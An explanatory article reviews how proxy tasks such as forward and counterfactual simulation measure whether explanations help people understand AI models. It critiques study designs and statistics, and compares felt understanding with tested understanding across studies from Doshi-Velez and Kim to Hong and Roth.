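# Choosing proxy tasks to measure how well explanations help people understand AI models

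## Proxy tasks, explanations and the kinds of understanding they measure

In research on explainable AI, a proxy task is a simplified task that study participants do in place of the real job an explanation is meant to help with. An example of a real job is a bank loan officer's decision on an application. An AI model recommends refusing the application, and the officer sees an explanation beside the recommendation before making the final decision. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a software toolkit for producing such explanations, describes a loan officer who wants to know why the model favours approving or denying the applicant, and to see similar applicants and how they repaid.

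Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the explanation helps. The direct way is to give it to half the bank's loan officers, withhold it from the others and wait to see which loans default. That takes a willing bank, confidential data, many hours of officers' time and probably years of repayments. So the researcher recruits a couple of hundred people online, shows them applications with the explanation attached, and asks them to guess what the model will recommend. People who guess well presumably understand something about the model, but that understanding may not help a loan officer make better lending decisions. Whether it would depends a good deal on which task the researcher picked.

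Some research does take place inside lenders. For *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) obtained proprietary loan records from a company whose officers decide small-business applications on an AI's recommendation. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* is a registered trial in which randomly chosen loan officers are to receive an AI assistant. Both concern what humans and AI contribute to lending, and neither isolates the contribution of an explanation. *Preference for Explainable AI* comes closer to doing so, but its participants only played loan officers, although the $10,000 loans they judged were real. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) is more typical. Its participants were laypeople who judged applicants from a public dataset, each described by eleven features. The study used loan decisions because taking the AI's advice carries a clear risk and a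 clear benefit, and because most laypeople know enough about borrowing to form a view.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here means information that a person sees about why a model gave an output. This definition is loose because the field has no strict one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote that a formal definition remained elusive, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still found no consensus. They had a language model review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve.

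The main types are easier to tell apart by example than by definition:

- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a weight for its influence on the output, so the officer might see that a missing credit history counted heavily against the applicant and a good income counted slightly in favour.
- An example-based explanation puts similar cases next to the one at hand.
- A rule states a condition under which the model gives a certain output, such as refusing anyone who has no credit history and asks for more than a certain sum.
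- A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have flipped the result: with a loan a fifth smaller, the model would have recommended approval.
- Concept-based explanations use ideas that a person already has, such as objects or shapes in a picture, in place of raw inputs such as pixels.
- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences; the step-by-step reasoning that a language model prints before its answer often serves as one.

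*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared four of these explanation types (examples, features, rules and counterfactuals) in simulated loan approvals. Some models, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because a person can read their decision logic directly. Researchers often run user studies on these models too.

User studies do not cover these types of explanation evenly. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of such studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that feature-based explanations were by far the most common. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned a small, self-selected group of 34 practitioners, and 70.6% used explanations of this type. Of the conference papers the same team analysed, however, only 18% were about feature attribution, compared with 31% about concept-based explanations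 and 19% about mechanistic interpretability, the analysis of a model's internal computations. There is therefore less evidence about how well proxy tasks work for the newer kinds of explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and most later writers on the subject have used their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks, such as loan officers deciding loans or doctors making diagnoses. The researcher measures whether the explanation achieves its purpose, such as catching more errors or reducing discrimination. Experts doing a shortened or partial version of the job also count. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much a human-written explanation helps another person with the same task. They regard success here as strong evidence because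 the evaluation tests the system's actual objective.

In human-grounded evaluation, people do simplified tasks that keep what Doshi-Velez and Kim call the essence of the target application. The participants are laypeople instead of experts, so they are cheaper and easier to find. In one such task, forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. Human-grounded evaluation suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure, because the researcher can keep the rest of the task constant.

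Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a score from the explanation, such as how few features it contains or how accurately it reflects what drives the model (its faithfulness). Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the score tracks something people need, but they also allowed it for immature methods and when human experiments would be unethical.

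In practice, most evaluations are done at the level that involves no people. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) could confirm a human study in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That share is almost certainly too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" but not for "user study", the most common name for this kind of work. They concede that the search might be off by a factor of ten, which would bring the share to 7%. Rong and colleagues, citing an earlier review, put it at about 20%. The estimates differ mostly because they count different papers, but in all of them a clear minority of papers include human studies. The usual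 reasons for not running one are cost and the time that ethics approval takes.

The word "proxy" can cause confusion because it has been used for different levels of evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) apply it to functionally-grounded evaluation, which they head "No humans, proxy tasks". There the proxy is a formal property that stands in for the quality of the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used "proxy task" for people predicting an AI's decision. They placed this closer to human-grounded evaluation, except that experts as well as laypeople can take part. Their experiments, in which a proxy task and a real decision gave different results, made the newer sense familiar. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* when they describe human-grounded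 evaluation as using simplified proxy tasks.

The older sense is still in use, though. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) criticises evaluation by "proxy properties" that are weakly tied to the purposes of explanations, and Moshkovitz and colleagues use the word both for laypeople's tasks and for automated scores in the same section. The newer sense is the useful one for anyone designing a study with participants, because it reserves "proxy task" for tasks that people do and treats a score that a computer produces alone as a metric.

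### Understanding, as felt and as tested

Proxy tasks are usually meant to measure understanding, a term researchers use in two senses. Subjective understanding is how well a person feels they understand the model. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire, which may be long or may be a single statement, such as "I understand this decision algorithm", that participants rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Objective understanding is how well a person understands the model when tested on a task.

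*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) measured both objective and subjective understanding in the same participants, in a study of systems that recommend things to groups. Objective understanding was the share of six questions that each person answered correctly. For subjective understanding, participants rated two statements about how well they understood, once before the six questions and once after, but the analysis used only the later ratings. Most studies measure only one kind of understanding. In the first version of Rong and colleagues' survey of 85 papers, 20 are listed under objective understanding and 17 under subjective, with only seven on both lists.

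Calling a measure of understanding "objective" overstates a little what any one test can show. Baer and colleagues scored participants on how often they correctly predicted a simulated AI's decisions. They based this measure on an account of understanding as a set of abilities, in which predicting the AI is some evidence of understanding but no single ability is all of it. For example, a loan officer might predict nearly every refusal and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model rejected the application.

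Rong and colleagues distinguish understanding the model from understanding the explanation itself. The distinction matters most for concept-based methods, where a participant may not recognise the concept on the screen. They also cite a proposal by Kenny and colleagues to divide a person's mental model (their working idea of how things behave) into models of the subject area, the AI and the explanation. Suppose laypeople judge loans better after seeing explanations that keep stressing credit history. They may have learned something about the AI, or they may have learned that credit history predicts repayment, which a banking textbook might have taught them just as well.

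Rong and colleagues describe the role of proxy tasks inconsistently. In section 4.2.2, on measurement, they write that questionnaires usually measure subjective understanding, while objective understanding requires a proxy task. But in section 7.2.5, on future research, they write of using proxy tasks "to measure subjective understanding", a phrase that appears in both the first version and the revised one. "Subjective" may be a slip for "objective". It can also make sense as written, because participants often fill in a questionnaire about a proxy task they have just done, and their ratings then depend on what that task was like. Buçinca and colleagues collected ratings of trust and mental demand this way. A broad reading fits both passages best, in which a proxy task is used to find out what understanding a person gains from an explanation, both felt and tested. Felt and tested understanding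 can differ within the same study, and a task that suits measuring one may not suit measuring the other.

### The survey and its four criteria

Section 7.2.5 of the survey by Rong and colleagues contains its most explicit advice on what makes a good proxy task. They went through five years of papers from nine conferences: four in human-computer interaction (CHI, IUI, UIST and CSCW), four in machine learning and AI (ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI), and FAccT, which deals with fairness and accountability. They also searched for papers that matched at least one term for explainable AI and one for user studies. They then read the results and kept only papers that used an explainable model or technique and assessed it with human subjects. The final version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2024, covers 97 papers.

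According to that version, a good proxy task has four features:

1. It has close connections to the real world.
2. Participants have some background knowledge of the task, but not so much that it affects their judgment or performance.
3. It is not too complicated to implement, or an implementation already exists that people built for some purpose other than explainable AI.
4. It has connections to existing work.

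The survey lists the four features in a single sentence, with no experiment to support them and no comparison of tasks that have them with tasks that lack them. Some of its other advice is better supported. For example, its recommendation to include a control group without explanations is backed by a long table of studies in which explanations failed to beat such a control. The earlier version of the survey, which covered 85 papers, did not include the list. The same passage there said only that a proxy task should closely reflect a real-world application.

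Only the first feature has a citation, to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who said that a simplified task should keep the essence of the real one. They also listed the question of which factors matter in designing such a task as an open problem, so the citation supports the aim but gives little guidance on how to meet it.

The survey's checklist for study design, a few pages earlier, differs slightly. It repeats the points about closeness to the real world and background knowledge, leaves out ease of implementation and links to existing work, and adds that the difficulty of the task needs careful balancing. The checklist also recommends recruiting participants who resemble the real users. For a tool meant for loan officers, that means people who know a great deal about loans, which is hard to reconcile with the second feature on the list.

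## How the common proxy tasks work and are scored

### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation with the loan model, a participant sees an application and predicts whether the model will approve or refuse it. As Doshi-Velez and Kim specified, a prediction is correct if it matches the model's decision, regardless of the true outcome. If the model refuses someone who would have repaid, a participant who predicted "refuse" is scored as correct.

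Two formulas cover most of the scoring:

simulation accuracy = predictions that match the model's output ÷ all predictions

effect of the explanation = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose one group sees no explanations and gets 62 of 100 predictions right, while a second group sees them and gets 74 of 100 right. The measured effect is a gain of 12 percentage points. Even if all 200 predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to +25 points. The interval is usually wider in practice because each participant makes many predictions, so small studies of this kind can easily miss a real effect.

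A high score suggests that the participant can predict the model's decisions on whole cases, but their reasons may still be wrong. For example, they might predict a refusal because the applicant's income is low, when the model refused because of a missing credit history. As long as low income and missing credit history tend to occur together, the score will not reveal the mistake.

In relative simulation, participants see several inputs and pick the one they think the model will score highest. For example, they might choose which of three loan applicants the model rates as most likely to repay. The score is the share of correct picks. This tests whether participants know how the model ranks cases, but not whether they know its cutoff for approval. A participant could rank every applicant correctly without knowing which of them the model would approve.

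### Changes, causes and mistakes

Counterfactual simulation tests whether people can tell what the model would do if the input were different. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the participant sees an application, the model's decision and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to decide differently. A participant might answer that the applicant should ask for a fifth less money. The researcher can then run the edited application through the model and count how often such edits change the decision. In Hase and Bansal's version, from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the researcher edits the input and the participant predicts the new output. This version is easier to run on a large scale and can be scored in the same way as forward simulation.

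Both versions test whether a participant knows what one particular decision depended on. They reveal little about how the model treats very different applicants. The editing version also has a loophole, since a participant who multiplies the applicant's income by ten may get an approval without knowing what income would have been enough. Even so, Rong and colleagues report that Arora and colleagues found differences in an editing task that did not appear in forward simulation.

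A marginal effect query tests whether people know the direction of a single feature's effect on the model's output. For example, the participant says whether a larger loan makes the model more likely to refuse an application, and the researcher checks the answer by changing the loan amount and running the model again. The score is the share of correct answers. The query usually doesn't test whether people know the size of the effect or how it depends on other features. Loan size might matter a lot for applicants without a credit history and hardly at all for the rest.

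In a feature importance query, participants say which features they think the model uses, and the researcher compares their answers with the features it does use. The researcher therefore has to know the correct answer, which is easy with a short decision tree or a model deliberately trained to rely on an odd feature, but much harder with a large neural network. The query also doesn't test whether participants understand how the features combine. Someone may know that a model uses credit history without knowing whether a bad credit history is enough to get an application refused.

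Rong and colleagues describe failure prediction as the accuracy of people's predictions on cases that the model gets wrong. Participants do the same task as in forward simulation, but only these cases count towards the score. A model that is right 90% of the time makes only about ten mistakes in 100 random cases, so researchers have to deliberately include more. The measure tests whether people know the model's weak points, but it doesn't count false alarms. With only two possible outputs, a participant who expected the model to be wrong every time would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore also have to report accuracy on the cases that the model gets right.

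Unlike these tasks, binary forced choice has no right answer. Participants see two explanations and pick the one they think is better, and each explanation's score is its share of the votes. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it a basic test of face validity. Like a questionnaire, it can show what people like, which may not be what helps them. It doesn't test any part of the participant's mental model, so a fluent but false explanation could beat an accurate one.

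### Controls, leaked answers and difficulty

The accuracy formula needs a comparison group that sees no explanations. In the example above, people reached 74% with the explanation and 62% without it, so the 74% alone would overstate how much the explanation helped. Comparing several explanations only with each other is not enough because, as Rong and colleagues point out, one will always score highest even if none of them helps. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, objected that earlier experiments, in which people used explanations to choose between text classifiers or improve them, had no control group to show whether people would have done as well unaided. Some researchers also include random explanations, to check that any benefit comes from the content and not from having something extra to look at.

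A second problem is that an explanation can give the answer away. In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described it, participants see an explanation of the same case whose output they must predict. Hase and Bansal objected that this often makes the task trivial. For example, LIME, a popular feature attribution method that fits a simple linear model around one case, includes a predicted probability in its explanation. If it shows an 80% probability of refusal, participants can copy the answer without learning how the model will treat the next applicant.

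The usual remedy is to explain some cases and test people on others. Written rationales are harder to deal with because they often state or strongly imply the model's conclusion. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score for how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output, controlling for how directly it reveals that output. They also trained models to write explanations that scored well on simulatability, penalizing them for leaking the answer.

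A task also has to be the right difficulty to distinguish good explanations from useless ones. If people already get 98% right without explanations, a perfect explanation can add at most two percentage points. If the task is so hard that everyone guesses between two answers, people will score about 50% however good the explanation is. Very simple models can make a task too easy. In one experiment with 1,250 laypeople, some participants saw the weights of the linear model whose output they were estimating. Alqaraawi and colleagues doubted that the results would generalise, because with such a model the task requires only simple multiplication.

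Their own study used a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. For each of 14 photographs, 64 participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse. In pilot studies, people had found images with high detection scores easy to predict and images near the detection threshold almost impossible, so the researchers picked images in between. Participants saw each test image beside 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half the participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most, for those 12 images but not for the test image. People with the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045).

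Rong and colleagues cite this study for the objection that forward simulation is "unrealistically complex" in areas such as computer vision. Alqaraawi and colleagues did not make that objection themselves, and attributed the low scores mainly to the limits of explaining one image at a time. A saliency map may show that a horse's legs mattered in one photograph, but people still have to work out how much the legs will matter in another, where the horse stands at a different angle. Saliency maps also cannot highlight properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting.

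The low scores fit both readings, but they are also partly due to the choice of images. The network was wrong on eight of the 14 photographs, and participants expected it to be right far more often than it was. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error, probably for the participants who saw maps.) So a score of about 60% does not show that people would find the network this hard to predict on ordinary photographs.

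The same participants also listed features that they thought the network was sensitive to, and the maps made a much bigger difference to these lists. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of the features named by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those named by everyone else. The researchers counted the kinds of features people named but didn't check whether the network used them, and participants may simply have repeated what the maps highlighted. The result is therefore weak support for replacing forward simulation with feature importance queries, which Rong and colleagues mention as an alternative.

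A better response to the objection might be to also test an explanation that should work, such as the human-written one that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend as a baseline for real tasks. If that explanation doesn't raise scores either, the task is probably too hard. If it raises scores where saliency maps don't, the problem is more likely to be the maps.

### Hase and Bansal's before-and-after test

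Hase and Bansal built many of these precautions into one design, and later researchers have borrowed from it. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a model that judged whether a film review was positive or negative, and others with one that used tabular data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four phases:

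1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the true answer and the model's prediction.
2. Without access to those examples, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true answer, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

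The researchers balanced the items so that the model was right on half of them. This matters because participants may answer from their own knowledge. The income model was about 83% accurate, so on a random sample, someone who always knew the true answer would have matched the model's predictions about 83% of the time without understanding the model. On the balanced items, the same person would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, each edit had an even chance of changing the model's prediction. Participants had to answer every item, because letting them skip some would have favoured explanations that apply to only a few cases.

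Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation. LIME gave weights for five features. Anchor gave a rule under which the model's prediction would very probably stay the same. The prototype method showed the most similar known case, and the decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that ended in a different prediction. A composite combined all four. The table shows how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed after they saw explanations. It groups the same responses once by type of data and once by type of test.

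| | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, those for LIME on the income data and for prototypes in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The confidence intervals were wide, roughly ±8 to 13 points, so the study cannot show that the other explanations were useless. Hase and Bansal urged caution for this reason.

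One of their examples shows how an explanation can be accurate and still not help. The model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made this prediction likely. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed several other words. Because the rule covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", it couldn't help participants predict how the model would rate the edited version. The model's prediction changed, and only seven of the 13 responses given after explanations were correct.

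The design also doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. The same people took both rounds, so by the second they had practised, and in the forward test they had also studied the 16 examples twice. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations alone, on the grounds that nothing else changed. A separate group that repeated everything without explanations would have shown how much the repetition contributed. The forward test also depended on memory, and some participants said they struggled to retain what they had learned. That may be why prototypes helped only in the counterfactual test, where participants could look at the explanation while they answered.

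### Language models that explain themselves

Researchers now use a similar before-and-after test on language models, which can write explanations of their own answers. A predictor, either a person or another language model, sees a question and the model's answer. In phase 1, the predictor guesses how the model will answer a changed version of the question. In phase 2, the predictor guesses again after reading the model's explanation of its original answer.

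*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) used this protocol with yes/no questions. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered no, explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and that the game would probably damage them. The changed question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to the standard size, shape and weight. A predictor who has read the explanation has to decide whether shape and weight were the real obstacle or whether the model would still answer no because of the damage.

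Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Chance could produce a gain of that size. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In written comments, participants who did well often found a criterion in the explanation and applied it to the new question. Others dropped a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter.

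The effect of explanations also depended on how the researchers changed the question. When they added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. On questions that GPT-3.5 had written, it fell from 56% to 54%. When they replaced words such as "all" with "some", people were already right 82% of the time without an explanation, which left little room for improvement. The same explanation can look more or less useful depending on who wrote the questions.

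Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors, which seemed to benefit far more than people did. GPT-3.5-turbo gained about 30 points on average and the stronger GPT-4.1 about 15. These gains are not comparable with the human result, because the language models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose.

This rule accounts for much of the difference. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% after it received GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. But the share of questions on which it guessed also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had flipped a coin each time it declined to guess, the overall gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

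In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), the same researchers, Hong and Roth, compared several kinds of explanation. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from a reading test, with both questions in a pair about the same short passage. The second question served as the "changed" question, so it could be quite unlike the original. GPT-5-mini predicted the answers of three small open models, and the score was the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. The table shows the explanation's effect, which is the phase 2 score minus the phase 1 score, in percentage points.

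| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the influential features | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

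Hong and Roth conclude that an explanation's content matters more than its fluency, because a plain template that quoted the key sentence did much better than a polished rewrite. They also tried random sentences from the passage with Llama, which gave a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence the attribution method picked.

It is less clear whether the predictor learned much about the particular model. When Hong and Roth gave it another model's reasoning instead of the target model's, it kept 79% to 98% of the gain, depending on the pair of models. They infer that most of the gain came from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

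The prompts suggest that this information may have come from explanations that repeated parts of the passage. The paper's formulas include the passage in the predictor's input, but the prompts in its appendix have no place for it. If the predictor never saw the passage, any explanation that quoted or summarised it supplied facts needed for the next question. In one example, the reasoning stated that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The changed question asked when that office was founded, and the predictor switched from a made-up date to "not answerable", which matched the model's answer. This is another form of leaked answer, even though the explanation was written for a different question.

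A second experiment in the same paper fits this suspicion. Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each target model, with or without explanations in the training data. At test time, the smaller model received the passage and the new question but no explanation. Training on the most influential sentences now made almost no difference, with changes between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The comparison is imperfect because learning from explanations in training is different from reading them before a guess. But the results suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds useful information beyond the text of the passage, at least for some models.

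## Whether people who feel they understand a model can predict it

In Hong and Roth's study, volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers became much more confident after reading its explanations, but hardly more accurate. If the explanations had been judged by questionnaire, they would probably have seemed successful. Other studies that also measured both felt and tested understanding in the same people help explain how the two can differ.

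### How researchers measure felt understanding

Researchers who use a single statement, such as one that begins "I understand how the AI...", usually ask participants to rate it on a five- or seven-point scale. Some researchers adapt longer questionnaires, including one written for recommender systems.

Rong and colleagues advise against relying on a single question, because it cannot cover everything a word like "trust" or "understanding" may mean. One loan officer may agree that they understand the model because they know it looks at credit history. Another who knows more may disagree because they can't tell how much weight the model gives credit history relative to income. A single answer is also noisy, and the researcher has no second answer to check it against.

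Longer scales solve only part of this problem, because extra items can make a measure more consistent without bringing it much closer to tested understanding. Baer and colleagues used five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a popular questionnaire that nobody has validated psychometrically. People's answers to the five statements had correlations with each other of between 0.65 and 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but no statement correlated more than 0.24 with how well people predicted the AI.

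Another remedy is to tell participants what the points on the scale mean. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) did this with a seven-point scale. A rating of 1 meant that people thought they could name the model's inputs and what it predicts. A 4 meant that they thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant that they thought they also understood the effect of individual values and how features interact. These descriptions at least let a researcher compare a person's rating with what that person actually knows.

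Participants may also rate the explanation when the researcher wants to know how well they understand the model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand matched how well they had grasped the information it stated. With the explanations they found easiest, people did well on the stated information and badly on information the explanation left out. For example, a loan officer might easily read a chart of feature weights without noticing that it omits how loan size and credit history combine.

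### Explanations with a known amount of error

A March 2026 study by Baer and colleagues tested how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps people predict an AI. The 200 participants, recruited online, all had at least a bachelor's degree. They looked at line charts and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to Class A or Class B.

The study used no real AI. The researchers drew each line as a random walk, in which every step goes up or down at random, and added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The added peak or valley took up 15% of the line and could appear anywhere. The random walk also produced peaks and valleys of about that size, so people could hardly find the added one without help.

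The help was a heatmap highlighting the part of the line the AI had supposedly used. One group saw the highlight in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways to overlap the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. Even a correct highlight showed only where to look and did not reveal the class. Participants made 20 training predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

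| Overlap with the true region | People | Mean test accuracy | Change from full overlap, in points (95% interval) | Cohen's d | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – | – | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) | −0.31 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | −0.76 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | −0.87 | 2 |

Cohen's d divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of their scores, so the drop at 70% overlap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Scores fell by a statistically significant 8.1 points from 85% to 70% overlap (d = −0.51), but by only 1.9 points from 70% to 55% (d = −0.15).

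Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make no difference. A simpler explanation for the plateau is that people with 70% overlap were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The first two drops, of 6.6 and 8.1 points, would also fit a steady decline that stops when people are reduced to guessing. The result therefore doesn't show that people tolerate explanations with 55% overlap as well as those with 70%, because both were nearly useless in this task. All four groups saw a heatmap, so the study also doesn't show whether the bad ones misled people or merely failed to help.

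Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With full overlap, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test items (80%) right, while many of the others did little better than chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used, and two coders compared their answers with the true rule. Of the 23 high scorers who had seen correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend or how much the line varied, and two reported no pattern.

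When the heatmaps were correct, people who could state the rule could usually apply it, and 12 of those 14 people scored at least 80%. With 85% overlap, only eight of the 17 who could state the rule scored that high. Knowing that peaks matter is of limited use when the heatmap partly highlights the wrong stretch of the line.

Some of the nine may have understood more than they could say. An abstract curve is hard to describe, and a participant could learn to link the highlighted shape to a class without being able to describe it. The coding was also rough, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Still, the nine resemble the loan officer who can predict refusals but can't tell applicants the reason.

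Across all four groups, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They may not have realised they were supposed to look at the line underneath.

### When ratings tracked accuracy

Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy did. With full overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their accuracy was close to chance.

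Individuals' ratings were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. In this full-overlap group, ratings of the five statements correlated with accuracy at between 0.28 and 0.43, while most of the correlations in the other groups were near zero. Baer and colleagues also split the full-overlap group at a score of 80%. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.33 among people who scored at least 80%, and between −0.15 and 0.10 among the rest.

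This is unsurprising for the two worst explanations. When people guess on 20 two-way questions, their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The observed standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so most of the differences between participants were probably luck, and people can't be expected to know how lucky their guesses were. The group with 85% overlap is more informative because some of its members did predict well, yet most of their ratings were unrelated to their scores.

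That finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it. With about 50 people, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.53, and the researchers presented these analyses as exploratory. If the finding is replicated, questionnaires are least useful when a researcher doesn't yet know whether the explanation is accurate, which is usually the case with a real model.

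### Better quiz scores without higher ratings

Whereas Baer and colleagues varied the accuracy of one kind of explanation, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) varied the kind of display in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They asked 199 online workers to study an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept.

A "white-box" display showed how an applicant's attributes added up to the decision, while a "black-box" display showed only the attributes and the decision. Each had a static version, in which people browsed fixed profiles, and an interactive version, in which they could change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

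Participants then took a 12-question quiz, with a bonus for correct answers. Five questions asked them to predict decisions, four asked which change would help an applicant most, and three asked about the effect of attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that people couldn't answer from general knowledge. Participants also rated one statement, "I understand the admission algorithm", from 1 to 7 as a measure of felt understanding. The averages below come from the study's regression results.

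| Display | Quiz score out of 12 | Self-rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only (control) | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 |

The interactive displays raised both quiz scores and ratings. The white-box displays, which showed the algorithm's inner workings, raised quiz scores but left ratings almost unchanged. Cheng and colleagues report a white-box gain of 1.09 questions, but the averages in the table give a gain of about 0.7, apparently because they counted the control group among the black-box displays.

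The researchers suggest that the white-box chart revealed how complicated the algorithm was, or took so much effort to read that people lost confidence. In either case, a study that used only the questionnaire would have missed the benefit. This is the opposite of the error in Hong and Roth's study.

Participants in the control group rated their understanding above the middle of the scale, even though they had seen no explanation of how the algorithm weighed its inputs. People who reported more experience with technology rated their understanding higher but did no better on the quiz. People with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right but didn't rate their understanding higher. Self-ratings may therefore partly measure how comfortable people are with computers.

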